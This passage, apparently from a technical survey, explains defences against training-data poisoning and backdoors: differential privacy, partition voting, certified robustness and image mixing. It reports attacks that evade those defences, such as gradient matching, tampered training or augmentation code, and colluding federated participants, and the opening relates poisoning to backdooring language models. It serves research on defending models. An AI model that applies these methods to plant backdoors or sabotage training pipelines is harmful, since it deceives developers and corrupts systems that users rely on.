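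With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the guaranteed cost reaches zero at 13 sequences, or about five documents. The bound on the backdoor's probability is also uninformative by then, because even if training on clean text could never produce this backdoor, the allowance for δ alone would exceed 100 per cent. Google would have needed an ε of about 0.0017, with δ = 0, to guarantee half the clean cost against 410 sequences. That is more than 1,000 times smaller than the ε it achieved.

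Even at ε = 2, private training greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma correctly answered 51.78 per cent of the questions in ARC-E, a set of easy school science questions, compared with 71.34 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without privacy. GPT-2, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 51.10 per cent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

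Souly and colleagues did not report a test of private training, so their result does not show that 250 documents would backdoor VaultGemma. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. This is encouraging, but the test measures only verbatim recall of particular passages. A privately trained model can still learn patterns that many examples share, such as a trigger repeated across 250 documents.

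### Why defences often do better than the bound

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners. In one experiment they trained a linear classifier with ε = 0.1 on 317 points in a plane, and the attacker tried to move its parameters towards chosen values. With ten points altered, the expected value of the attacker's objective (lower is better for the attacker) was 3.43, which they did not consider a significant reduction. Altering all 317 points reduced it to 1.20.

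Ma and colleagues also used medical records of 310 patients, each labelled as having a normal or abnormal spine. The attacker could alter up to 100 records and wanted the classifier to label a small group of abnormal patients as normal. With ε again at 0.1, the expected cost fell below the researchers' threshold for a successful attack.

In all these experiments, the expected cost stayed above the theoretical minimum. Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The theorem uses only the definition of privacy, so analysing how a particular learner works might yield a stronger bound. Their attacks may also have been too weak. With 100 altered points, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 moved the expected cost closer to the minimum.

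Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) restate the theorem in *DP-InstaHide* for a defence that mixes images and adds noise to them. They also observe that private methods protect better than the theorem predicts, and they think this is probably because the worst case rarely occurs. For DP-SGD, the worst case is a poisoned example whose gradient has the full length C and points in the same harmful direction at every step that includes it. An attacker would find it hard to make a real image produce such gradients throughout training.

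But a result that beats the bound is evidence only about the attacks the researchers tried. Hong and colleagues added far too little noise for a useful ε. Their defence still stopped most single poisons on Purchase-100, but it failed completely against the thousands of copies of one coat. A bound calculated for the same training would have been correct in both cases, though too weak to be useful.

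### Voting among separately trained models

Other guarantees start from poisoning instead of privacy. The simplest to follow is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), introduced by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. DPA assigns each training example to one of N partitions by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, so an attacker's example can't change where the others go. It then trains one classifier on each partition without any randomness, so the same partition always produces the same classifier. All N classifiers vote on the label of each new input.

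Adding or removing a training example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, each changed vote can narrow the lead by two at most. Ignoring ties, R added or removed examples cannot change the result as long as

R < (n₁ − n₂)/2

With 100 partitions and a vote of 70 to 20, the result is certain to withstand 24 changes, whatever the attacker adds. The defender can calculate this number for each input from its vote. An altered image can count as two changes, because the fixed rule may move it to another partition.

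DPA's weakness is that each classifier trains on very little data. Even a unanimous vote of 100 classifiers tolerates only 49 changes. To withstand the 500 altered images of the gradient-matching attack, a defender would need at least 1,001 partitions, even if every altered image stayed in its original partition. Each classifier would then learn from about 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or five per class.

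The guarantee also compares two ensembles given the same input, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data. If the input is an image containing a trigger, the vote can show that the poison didn't change how the ensemble classifies it. The trigger itself may still have affected the classification, since it could also confuse an ensemble trained on clean data.

### Covering the training data and the input together

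Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026). A model trained on poisoned data must make the same prediction for an altered input as a model trained on clean data makes for the original input. They allow the attacker R changes to the training set and a change of limited size to the input.

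Their method relies on randomized smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to the input, classifies many noisy versions and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer leads by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input can't shift the probabilities enough to change the result. Differentially private training is also random, and the same reasoning applies to small changes in the training data. The hard part is combining the two sources of randomness into one guarantee.

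A single pair of ε and δ loses too much information for this. Saxena and colleagues use the privacy profile, a curve δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, and combine the curves for training and input noise numerically. If p₁ is the probability of the leading class and p₂ that of the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

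For DPA with N partitions, the combined curve has a simple form:

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_input(ε)

where δ_input is the curve for the noise on the input. If we pick one of the N classifiers at random, R changes can have affected it with probability R/N at most, and the formula then assumes that the attacker controls its answer. In the remaining cases only the change to the input matters.

Suppose a problem has two classes and 100 partitions, and a random classifier given a random noisy version of the image is right 95 per cent of the time. If the attacker changes 10 partitions and alters the input by a distance of half the noise's standard deviation, the formula guarantees the correct class a share of at least 78 per cent, so the prediction can't change. If the attacker changes 40 partitions and alters the input by the same distance, the guaranteed share is 49 per cent, which is below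 half, so the guarantee fails.

For DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues treat additions and removals separately. This requires checking R + 1 cases but gives a tighter result. They point out that an earlier certificate by Shijie Liu and colleagues did not account for the larger shift in the gradient sum that several poisons can cause together. They report higher certified accuracy than that method on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which the defender can prove that R changes would not alter the answer.

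Their settings allow a rough estimate of how many poisons this covers. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 8 epochs with a noise multiplier of 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of about 128 images. They found that DP-SGD with settings like these behaves almost like a single addition of Gaussian noise. By that approximation, if 99 per cent of training runs agree on an image's class, the prediction is safe against about 48 added or removed training images, or about 26 if 90 per cent agree. (These two figures are calculated from the settings, not published results.) An altered image again counts as two changes, so the guarantee falls far short of covering 500 altered images.

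The guarantee applies to the majority answer of many trained models, not to any single model. To establish 99 per cent agreement with 95 per cent confidence, a defender would have to train about 300 models and see them all agree. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge how much training this requires, and note that developers can do it in advance and in parallel. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in that earlier data.

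*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the defender set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how far each image and label may change, and how far the test input may change. This suits clean-label attacks, because the guarantee only has to cover slight changes to each image rather than arbitrary replacements. The training procedure draws random subsets of the data and adds noise to the images and labels.

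All such joint guarantees require a limit on the size of the trigger. In one set of MNIST experiments, Saxena and colleagues allowed the attacker to change the test image by up to 0.2, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a nine-pixel white square like the one in the *STRIP* experiment, placed on a black corner, changes the image by 3, which is 15 times the limit.

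## Attacks that get through clipped and noised training

The proved bounds cover so few poisoned examples that a developer using DP-SGD as a defence has to rely mainly on experiments. Other researchers have tested the backdoors and adaptive attacks that Hong and colleagues left out. DP-SGD worked well against simple triggers, but less well against attackers who made poisoned gradients look ordinary, designed their poison with clipping in mind, or tampered with the training program.

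### Simple triggers

Du, Jia and Song ran the first test on a backdoor in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019), a few months before Hong and colleagues published their proposal. They treated poisoned examples as outliers, which a private learner should fit badly because no single example can influence it much. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and labelled each altered image as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. The table compares ordinary training with training that clipped each example's gradient to a length of 1 and added no noise.

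| Training digits poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, clipping only | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.85% | 0.23% | 98.93% | 97.66% |
| 1% | 97.12% | 0.35% | 98.95% | 97.84% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.3% | 99.11% | 97.46% |

Clipping stopped the backdoor almost completely and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Adding a little noise, up to a multiplier of 0.1, made hardly any difference.

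Surprisingly, clipping worked against 3,000 poisoned digits, even though clipped gradients that point the same way still add up. The choice of labels may explain this. The trigger sends each digit to a different class, so a marked 3 and a marked 8 push the network towards different answers, and their gradients add up less than they would if every marked digit had the same label. Du and colleagues did not test a trigger with a single target class, which should be easier for a network to learn.

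They also looked for the poison by ranking the training examples by the trained network's loss on them. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent when all the poisoned examples come first. With 1 per cent of the digits poisoned, the score was 27.02 per cent after ordinary training and 92.11 per cent after training with clipping. An ordinary network has learned the poisoned labels by the end of training, so its loss on most of them is low. A developer could therefore train once with clipping, delete the examples with the highest loss and retrain normally. The first run would be slow, because DP-SGD made an epoch up to 80 times longer in their experiments.

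Du and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it doesn't explain these results. The theorem gives a minimum gap between a private learner's loss on outliers and its loss on ordinary examples, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the data contain c outliers, one of the terms subtracted from that minimum is 2(e^(cε) − 1). With 600 poisoned digits, this term alone removes any guaranteed gap unless ε is below about 0.0007. The theorem doesn't apply to clipping without noise, which has no finite ε.

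Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, used enough noise for a real privacy guarantee. They retrained the final layers of a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. For the attack, they picked two classes at random, put a small square patch on images from the first and relabelled them as the second. With half of the first class poisoned and no defence, the model classified 98.1 per cent of patched test images from the first class as the second. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.24 per cent.

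They then poisoned only a tenth of the class (500 images) and looked for the largest ε that kept the attack success rate at or below 1 per cent. DP-SGD met this limit at ε = 2, with a clean accuracy of 88.67 per cent. The defence again did far better than its theoretical bound.

With ε fixed at 1, the attack's success rate rose as Razmi and colleagues poisoned more of the class. It also changed with the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping norm, and they point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily choose the best norm. They suspect that a model trained with a low learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping norm barely learns the ordinary images but still learns the patch, because the patch is always the same. Hong and colleagues saw something similar with their thousands of copies of one coat image.

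Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a private method that resembles Deep Partition Aggregation. PATE trains many "teacher" networks on separate parts of the data. The teachers vote on labels for a second set of images, and a "student" network learns from the winning labels. PATE normally adds noise to the votes to protect privacy. It gave the best results of any method against the stronger attack when it added no noise, and so had no privacy guarantee, and the student learned only from images on which enough teachers agreed.

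In both groups' experiments, a method with no privacy guarantee stopped the backdoor. This fits a 2021 argument by Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea, as reported by Razmi and colleagues, that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning and that DP-SGD's resistance may come from settings other than the noise.

A faster option is to add noise only to the labels. One such method, ALIBI, also kept the attack success rate at or below 1 per cent with ε = 2. Its clean accuracy was 89.53 per cent, and it trained in 59 seconds, compared with 140 for DP-SGD. But its guarantee covers only changes to labels, so it does not extend to clean-label attacks.

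None of the attackers in these experiments adapted to the defence. They also used conspicuous, mislabelled examples, which are the most likely to produce unusual gradients.

### Poison with ordinary-looking gradients

Gradient shaping relies on poisoned gradients being longer than clean ones or pointing in a different direction. Gradient matching, which makes faint changes to correctly labelled images, leaves much smaller differences for the defence to exploit. The attacker optimises only the direction of the poisons' combined gradient, not its length.

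To see why this matters, let g be the average gradient of a batch, and let a be the gradient that the target image would produce if it were in the training set with the attacker's label. One training step of size η changes the loss for that wrong label by approximately

−η · ‖g‖ · ‖a‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and a. As long as the cosine is positive, every step makes the mistake more likely. Geiping and colleagues measured this cosine while training on CIFAR-10. On poisoned data it stayed positive throughout, whereas on clean data it turned negative, so ordinary training was steering the network away from the mistake.

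Clipping the whole batch's gradient shortens g but doesn't change the angle, so it slows the attack and the useful learning equally. Clipping each example's gradient separately can change the angle, because it reduces the weight of the examples with the longest gradients. This helps only if the poisoned examples have long gradients, and a slightly altered, correctly labelled picture may not have one.

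Borgnia and colleagues report that gradient matching succeeded 86.25 per cent of the time against DP-SGD with a noise level of 0.01. Geiping and colleagues measured 90 per cent without a defence, using the same type of network and the same limits on the poison, so DP-SGD seems to have made almost no difference. In the same comparison, a form of mixup reduced the success rate to 5 per cent. The attacker apparently didn't know about either defence, since Borgnia and colleagues also give 5 per cent for mixup against a non-adaptive attack.

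But Borgnia and colleagues clipped the gradient of each batch instead of each example, so this was not a proper test of DP-SGD. They had little choice with this network, because its batch normalisation rescales the signals inside it using their average and spread across the batch, which makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch. With whole-batch clipping, only the noise could have stopped the attack, and there was too little of it. We can therefore conclude from the 86.25 per cent figure that a weak substitute for DP-SGD fails, but we learn little about DP-SGD itself.

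Geiping and colleagues had already tried stronger noise. They call strong differential privacy the only existing defence that could even partly limit their attack. Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the network represented the poisoned images much like clean ones. However, noise strong enough to push the attack's success rate below 15 per cent also reduced validation accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Geiping and colleagues used the same type of network as Borgnia and colleagues, so they probably clipped whole batches too.

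Yang and colleagues' comparison showed a similar loss of accuracy, but it may have had the same flaw. A proper test would need a network without batch normalisation and an attacker who designed the poison to work despite gradient clipping.

Larger datasets seem to favour the attacker. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05 per cent of ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, and the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against an undefended network trained from scratch. They could prepare it in less than four hours on one graphics processor. They also note that private training is even harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

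### Poison designed for clipping

Clipping is most useful against poisons that depend on large gradients. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed a poison that works with small gradients. They wanted to measure the privacy of DP-SGD, not to mislead a classifier. A privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε, but the true value for a particular training procedure could be much lower. Their experiments give a lower limit on that value.

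The audit compares many models trained on clean data with many trained on the same data after k examples have been replaced by poison. A simple test then labels each model as poisoned or not. Suppose that the test flags a share p₁ of the poisoned models and a share p₀ of the clean ones. If δ is 0, the definition of differential privacy requires p₁ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀, and therefore

ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p₁/p₀)

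If the test flags far more of the poisoned models than the clean ones, ε can't be small. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models of each kind and replaced p₁ and p₀ with cautious estimates, so the result holds with 99 per cent confidence. With that many models, even a perfect test can prove only that ε is at least 4.54.

An ordinary backdoor gave only a weak lower bound on ε. The backdoor was a white square in the corner of some FashionMNIST pictures, and the model was trained with clipping but no noise. Training without noise has no finite ε, but the attack showed only that ε was at least 0.11, so this attack alone would make clipping look like excellent protection.

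Their own poison pushes the model's parameters in a direction where the clean data cause little variation. Even a small push stands out there, so clipping the gradient does less to hide it. They used at most eight poisoned examples per model. The table shows what they could prove about ε for a small network trained to tell T-shirts from trousers with a clipping norm of 1.

| Upper limit on ε from the privacy proof | Lower limit, same starting parameters every time | Lower limit, ordinary random starting parameters |
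|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| None (clipping without noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

When every training run started from the same parameters and added no noise, the test identified the poisoned models perfectly, despite the clipping. Random starting parameters made the poisoned models much harder to identify, although the privacy proof does not account for this randomness.

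The clipping norm also affected the lower limit on ε. With random starting parameters and a proved ε of 4, the lower limit was 0.08 at a clipping norm of 0.5 and 0.54 at a norm of 2. Accuracy was between 96 and 98 per cent in every setting. Hong and colleagues were therefore right that clipping has a benefit of its own that the privacy proof doesn't account for. Clipping makes even a poison designed with clipping in mind harder to detect in the finished model, but doesn't remove the poison's effect.

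On Purchase-100, the shopping records that Hong and colleagues had used, the audit showed that ε was at least 0.46 for a small network with a proved ε of 4. The true value lies between 0.46 and 4, so a better proof could still improve the guarantee, but not enough to cover many poisoned examples. Even if ε were exactly 0.46, Ma and colleagues' formula would guarantee only 40 per cent of the clean cost against two poisoned examples and 1 per cent against ten.

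The audit checks only whether the model's output on the poisoned example reveals that the example was in the training data. It doesn't show that eight poisoned examples can make a model misread a stop sign, because the change that is easiest to detect may have no effect on any real picture. Still, this attacker used exact knowledge of how DP-SGD works and did far better than the standard backdoor. On FashionMNIST, the lower bounds on ε were on average nearly four times as high.

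### An attacker inside the training program

DP-SGD limits the influence of each example only if the training program works as intended. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider an attacker who changes the program instead of the data. Developers routinely build on open-source code with dozens of contributors, and the attacker slips a change into the part that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model. During training, the altered code creates inputs containing the trigger from the victim's clean data and makes the network learn the backdoor as a second task.

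Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this attack on an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet, with a trigger that made the network classify any image as a hen. They fine-tuned it with a clipping norm of 10 and a noise level of 0.05. These settings stopped an ordinary attack that poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. With the altered code, however, the network still classified 99.15 per cent of triggered images as hens, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 66 per cent.

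Clipping suppresses examples whose gradients are much larger than the rest, and this attack has no such examples. Every gradient combines a part for the ordinary task with a part for the backdoor. Clipping shrinks both parts by the same factor, so their relative size stays the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried only one combination of clipping and noise, but more noise would presumably harm both tasks.

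They knew about gradient shaping but hardly needed to adapt to it, because the basic attack was enough to defeat it. To evade two other kinds of defence, they had to give the network an additional training goal. They expect gradient shaping to work better against a faster version of the attack that interferes with only some of the batches, but they did not measure this.

The guarantee of differential privacy assumes an honest training program, so it doesn't apply when an attacker has tampered with the training code. A developer with trustworthy data would have no reason to use DP-SGD as a defence against poisoning anyway. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest checking the program instead. An expert would inspect and sign a record of the operations that a correct loss computation performs, and the developer would compare every training step with that record. Tampered code has to run the network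 additional times on the triggered inputs, which adds operations that aren't in the record. The check fails if the attacker can also change the record, or finds a way to alter the model without adding operations.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the resulting parameter updates to a server, which combines them. The server can limit the length of each update and add noise, much as DP-SGD does with the gradients of single examples. But a malicious participant can write an update directly, without having to find a real image that produces a harmful gradient, and can give it the full permitted length in whatever direction serves the attack.

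Limiting the length of updates is likely to be least effective when the backdoor concerns rare inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention earlier work on federated learning in which the trigger was an unusual feature of an unaltered picture, such as a car in a rare colour. Honest participants rarely have pictures of such cars, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor, and a series of small malicious updates may be enough to plant it.

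Participants can also add the privacy noise themselves before they send their updates. Li and Sun (2026) explain in *Backdoor Attack on Differentially Private Federated Learning* that a malicious participant who leaves out the noise can plant a strong backdoor but is easier to detect. Adding the noise makes the attacker harder to distinguish from honest participants but usually weakens the backdoor.

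Li and Sun's attack, Ring, avoids this trade-off by using several participants who work together. Each adds fake noise that resembles the noise honest participants add. When the server combines their updates, the fake noise cancels out and the backdoor remains. In a symposium poster, Li and Sun report a success rate of about 98.5 per cent across four datasets, three ways of dividing the data unevenly among participants, and six defences, with little risk of detection.

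Ring works only if participants supply their own noise. In ordinary DP-SGD, one program adds noise after summing the clipped gradients, so an attacker who controls only training examples cannot fake the noise.

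## Mixing training images to dilute the poison

Clipping leaves a poisoned picture unchanged and limits its effect on the parameters, but a developer can also change the picture before training on it. Most image classifiers already train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of their images, because this helps them cope with new pictures. The technique is called data augmentation. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tests whether stronger augmentation, which blends images or cuts them up, also disables poison. Stronger augmentation takes only a small change to the training program and doesn't require a separate gradient for each example.

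### Four ways to alter a training image

Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of images. The program draws k examples at random and combines them:

x̂ = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ  and  ŷ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and k is the mixture width. Each label yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so ŷ is a soft label that divides the 1 among several classes. Ordinary mixup combines two images with random weights. Borgnia and colleagues (2021) gave all k images the same weight, 1/k, to simplify the mathematics.

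Suppose an attacker puts a white square on a picture of a truck. The square has brightness 1 and its surroundings 0.2, so it stands out by 0.8. If we average this picture with one of a deer that has brightness 0.2 in the same area, the square's brightness drops to 0.6 and it stands out by only 0.4. The soft label is half truck and half deer. If we average four pictures, adding a frog and a ship that are equally dark in that area, the square stands out by 0.2 and the label is a quarter truck.

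Mixing images doesn't change the total amount of poison. If 1 per cent of the training images are poisoned, about 2 per cent of two-way mixtures contain a poisoned image at half strength, and about 4 per cent of four-way mixtures contain one at quarter strength. Mixing therefore helps only if diluting a poison weakens its effect more than proportionally.

Borgnia and colleagues give a reason to expect this for targeted poisoning. They say the attack "gerrymanders" the network's decision boundary, bending it around one target image while nearby training images keep their correct labels. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually between training images, which makes such a bend harder to create.

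CutMix replaces a random rectangle of one image with the same part of another. If M is a grid with a 0 for each pixel inside the rectangle and a 1 for each pixel outside it, then

x̂ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂  and  ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and λ is the share of the area that still shows the first image. On a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, λ = 0.75 gives a rectangle of 16 by 16. If x₁ is the truck with the white square and x₂ is the deer, the label is three-quarters truck whether or not the rectangle covers the square.

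Cutout paints a random rectangle black and leaves the label unchanged. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it minimises the average over all images of

maxⱼ L(f(x̂ᵢⱼ; θ), yᵢ)

where x̂ᵢⱼ is the jth version of image i. Borgnia and colleagues combined the two methods by giving MaxUp four cutout versions of each image to choose from.

### Cutting up a patch

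To test these methods against a backdoor, Borgnia and colleagues put a random 4-by-4-pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 training images from one class, the target class, and kept the images' correct labels. They then put the pattern on test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. The table shows averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

| Training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
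|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When the attacker patched the whole target class, the network learned to recognise that class by its patch. Clean accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, close to the ten points that a ten-class model loses if it gets one class entirely wrong.

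Mixup didn't help in this case because it weakens the patch and the label by the same factor. If trucks are the target class, a mixture with a half-strength truck also has a half-strength patch and a label that is half truck. The patch's strength still matches the truck's share of the label, so the network can keep relying on the patch and ignoring the truck.

CutMix breaks this link because a rectangle from another picture can cover the patch while leaving most of the truck visible and the label still mostly "truck". The network then has to learn what trucks look like, which explains why clean accuracy also recovered. When the attacker patched only a tenth of the class, the network had to learn this anyway from the unpatched trucks, which may be why even mixup roughly halved the attack's success rate.

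The benefit of CutMix probably varies widely between pairs of classes. Borgnia and colleagues (2020) averaged only four runs of a similar experiment. The attack still succeeded against CutMix 23 per cent of the time with a tenth of the class patched, and 36 per cent with the whole class patched.

CutMix also did better than mixup against two subtler backdoors whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. One alters the patched training images to make them harder to recognise, so the network relies more on the patch. Borgnia and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 65 per cent to 25 per cent with mixup and 15 per cent with CutMix. The other, the hidden-trigger backdoor, uses training images that show no patch but activate the network's internal layers much as patched images do. Its success rate fell from 60 per cent to 20 per cent with mixup and 10 per cent with CutMix.

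### Poison aimed at one image

The same comparison included two targeted attacks on pretrained networks. The feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs* succeeded 80 per cent of the time under ordinary training, but only 5 per cent of the time with either mixup or CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues explain that the attacker makes each of these poisons separately, so mixing easily disturbs them.

A later attack, Convex Polytope, uses a group of poisoned images that surround the target in the network's internal representation. It was much harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 95 per cent to 70 with mixup and 50 with CutMix. Two defences that filter out suspicious training images did worse, leaving the success rate at 90 and 75 per cent.

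Borgnia and colleagues then tested gradient matching, the strongest of the targeted attacks, on networks trained from scratch. They also tested an adaptive version, in which the attacker designs the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. The table combines the success rates from the 2021 paper with the accuracies and the undefended baseline from the 2020 paper.

| Training | Attack success, defence unexpected | Attack success, defence expected | Clean accuracy |
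|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72.73% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5.26% | 20% | 86.05% |

Four-way mixup held the attack's success rate to 5 per cent, but the rate rose to 55 per cent when the attacker adapted to it. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup is easy to plan for because the whole altered image always appears in the mixture, only fainter, whereas with CutMix the attacker can't know which part will survive. That explanation doesn't fit the result for cutout, which also removes a random part of the image but did worst against the adaptive attack.

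Preparing the attack for CutMix seems to have weakened it, but an attacker can still use the standard poison. A developer who relies on CutMix should therefore expect the higher figure of 75 per cent.

The percentages are imprecise because each comes from about 20 attacks. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in 20 is compatible with a true success rate between almost zero and 25 per cent, and 11 successes in 20 with a rate between 32 and 77 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so preparation clearly helps an attacker against four-way mixup.

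MaxUp's increase from 5.26 to 20 per cent could be chance. The range for its 20 per cent is 6 to 44 per cent, which overlaps with the range for four-way mixup, so MaxUp may not be the better defence. Some settings probably had fewer than 20 runs, because no whole number of successes out of 20 gives 72.73 or 81.25 per cent, but 8 out of 11 and 13 out of 16 do.

The title of the 2020 paper claims protection without a loss of accuracy. Cutout, CutMix and two-way mixup kept accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary training, but the adaptive attack succeeded against each of them at least 60 per cent of the time. Four-way mixup and MaxUp protected better but reduced accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points. That is still a better tradeoff than the stronger DP-SGD setting in the same tests, which reduced accuracy by more than 10 points and let the adaptive attack succeed 40 per cent of the time.

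A smaller test on ImageNet gave a similar ranking. Of ten attacks, nine succeeded under ordinary training, five against two-way mixup and three against four-way mixup. With so few attacks, the true success rate against four-way mixup could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

A more determined attacker might do better than these adaptive tests suggest. Researchers who attack trained models often design an altered image to work on average across many random transformations, which helps it survive defences that transform the input. A poisoner could similarly design images to work on average across random mixtures.

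### Triggers that mixing doesn't remove

CutMix stops a patch trigger by separating the patch from the label, so it has less to disrupt when the training images contain no patch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind. It uses gradient matching to make poisoned images produce a similar gradient to mislabelled images with the trigger, and the victim's network learns to respond to a patch that it never saw in training.

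With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images altered, the backdoor worked on 85.27 per cent of triggered test images after ordinary training and 69.75 per cent after training with mixup. Souri and colleagues give margins of about 6 and 11 percentage points, so the ranges overlap and mixup may have made little difference. The fall was much larger for the older hidden-trigger backdoor, from 60 to 20 per cent. That attack depends on a pretrained network, and it succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time when Souri and colleagues tried it on networks trained from scratch. Their main comparison of defences did not include CutMix or four-way mixup.

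An attacker can also get around CutMix by spreading the trigger over the whole image. The Blend attack adds a faint fixed pattern to the entire image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. *FLARE* (2024) reports that Blend succeeded on every triggered image and WaNet on 97.83 per cent, with clean accuracies of 93.65 and 92.53 per cent. These networks were trained without any defence, so the figures don't measure resistance to mixing.

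Such triggers are likely to survive CutMix, however. If three-quarters of a mixed image comes from a picture with the trigger, the mixed image contains three-quarters of the pattern, and the attacker's class gets three-quarters of the label. The amount of trigger matches the label, as it did when mixup blended fully patched images. Cutout has a similar problem, because any part of the image it leaves visible still contains the repeated pattern.

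*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses a whole-image trigger and also keeps the labels correct. The trigger is a faint pattern calculated to make pictures of the target class look even more typical of that class to a network. The attacker needs example images from the target class and some unrelated public images, but no access to the rest of the training data.

On CIFAR-10, the attackers added the pattern to only 25 of the 50,000 training images, all of them birds. When they made the pattern three times as strong on the test images, the network classified 97.36 per cent of pictures from other classes as birds. On a collection of celebrity faces, poisoning three of 12,454 images was enough for a success rate of 99.89 per cent.

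The victims in these experiments trained with random crops and either flips or rotations, so the attack survives ordinary augmentation. Zeng and colleagues did not include mixup or CutMix in their main tests of defences. Both methods train the network to recognise a class from a faint or partial view of its typical features. This trigger consists of such features, so mixing may well leave it intact. Zeng and colleagues argue that any defence that removed the trigger would first damage accuracy on ordinary images.

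Mixing also assumes that most of the other images are clean. Souri and colleagues point out that in many recent indiscriminate attacks on neural networks, the attacker alters the entire training set. They consider this unrealistic in many settings, but a company that publishes its data might do it to stop others from training on it, a case that Liam Fowl and colleagues studied in 2021. Mixup would still weaken each alteration, but every image in the mixture would have one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixup gave no protection when every image in a class was patched, which is a small-scale version of this problem.

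### Attacks through the augmentation code

A developer who adopts one of these defences usually installs someone else's code for it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who tampers with this code can plant a backdoor even when the original dataset is clean. The attacker can change images, and sometimes labels, as they pass through the augmentation program, but can't see the network being trained.

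In the simplest version, the trigger is an ordinary transformation. For example, the altered code rotates some images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to the attacker's class. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 assigned every rotated test image to that class. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 94.66 per cent, compared with 94.43 per cent for a network without the backdoor.

When the attacker's code also used CutMix as a trigger, the attack succeeded over 99 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, again with no loss of clean accuracy. A developer who looked through the augmented images might notice a rotated truck with the wrong label, but this version is harder to spot because genuine CutMix also changes labels. Rance and colleagues expect augmentation to be a weaker defence against their attacks than against an ordinary patch, because a later transformation doesn't undo the earlier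 one, but they did not test this.

Another version produces only correctly labelled images that the genuine program could have made. It uses AugMix, which blends an image with randomly distorted copies of itself. The tampered program instead chooses distortions that give a batch of clean images nearly the same gradient as a batch containing a backdoor. After ten epochs of normal training and ten tampered batches, the network misclassified up to 95.77 per cent of triggered images as the attacker wanted. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.1 per cent, against 83.83 per cent without the attack. Searching the images for poison would find nothing, but a careful reading of the code could reveal the attack. The extra computation also slows training noticeably.

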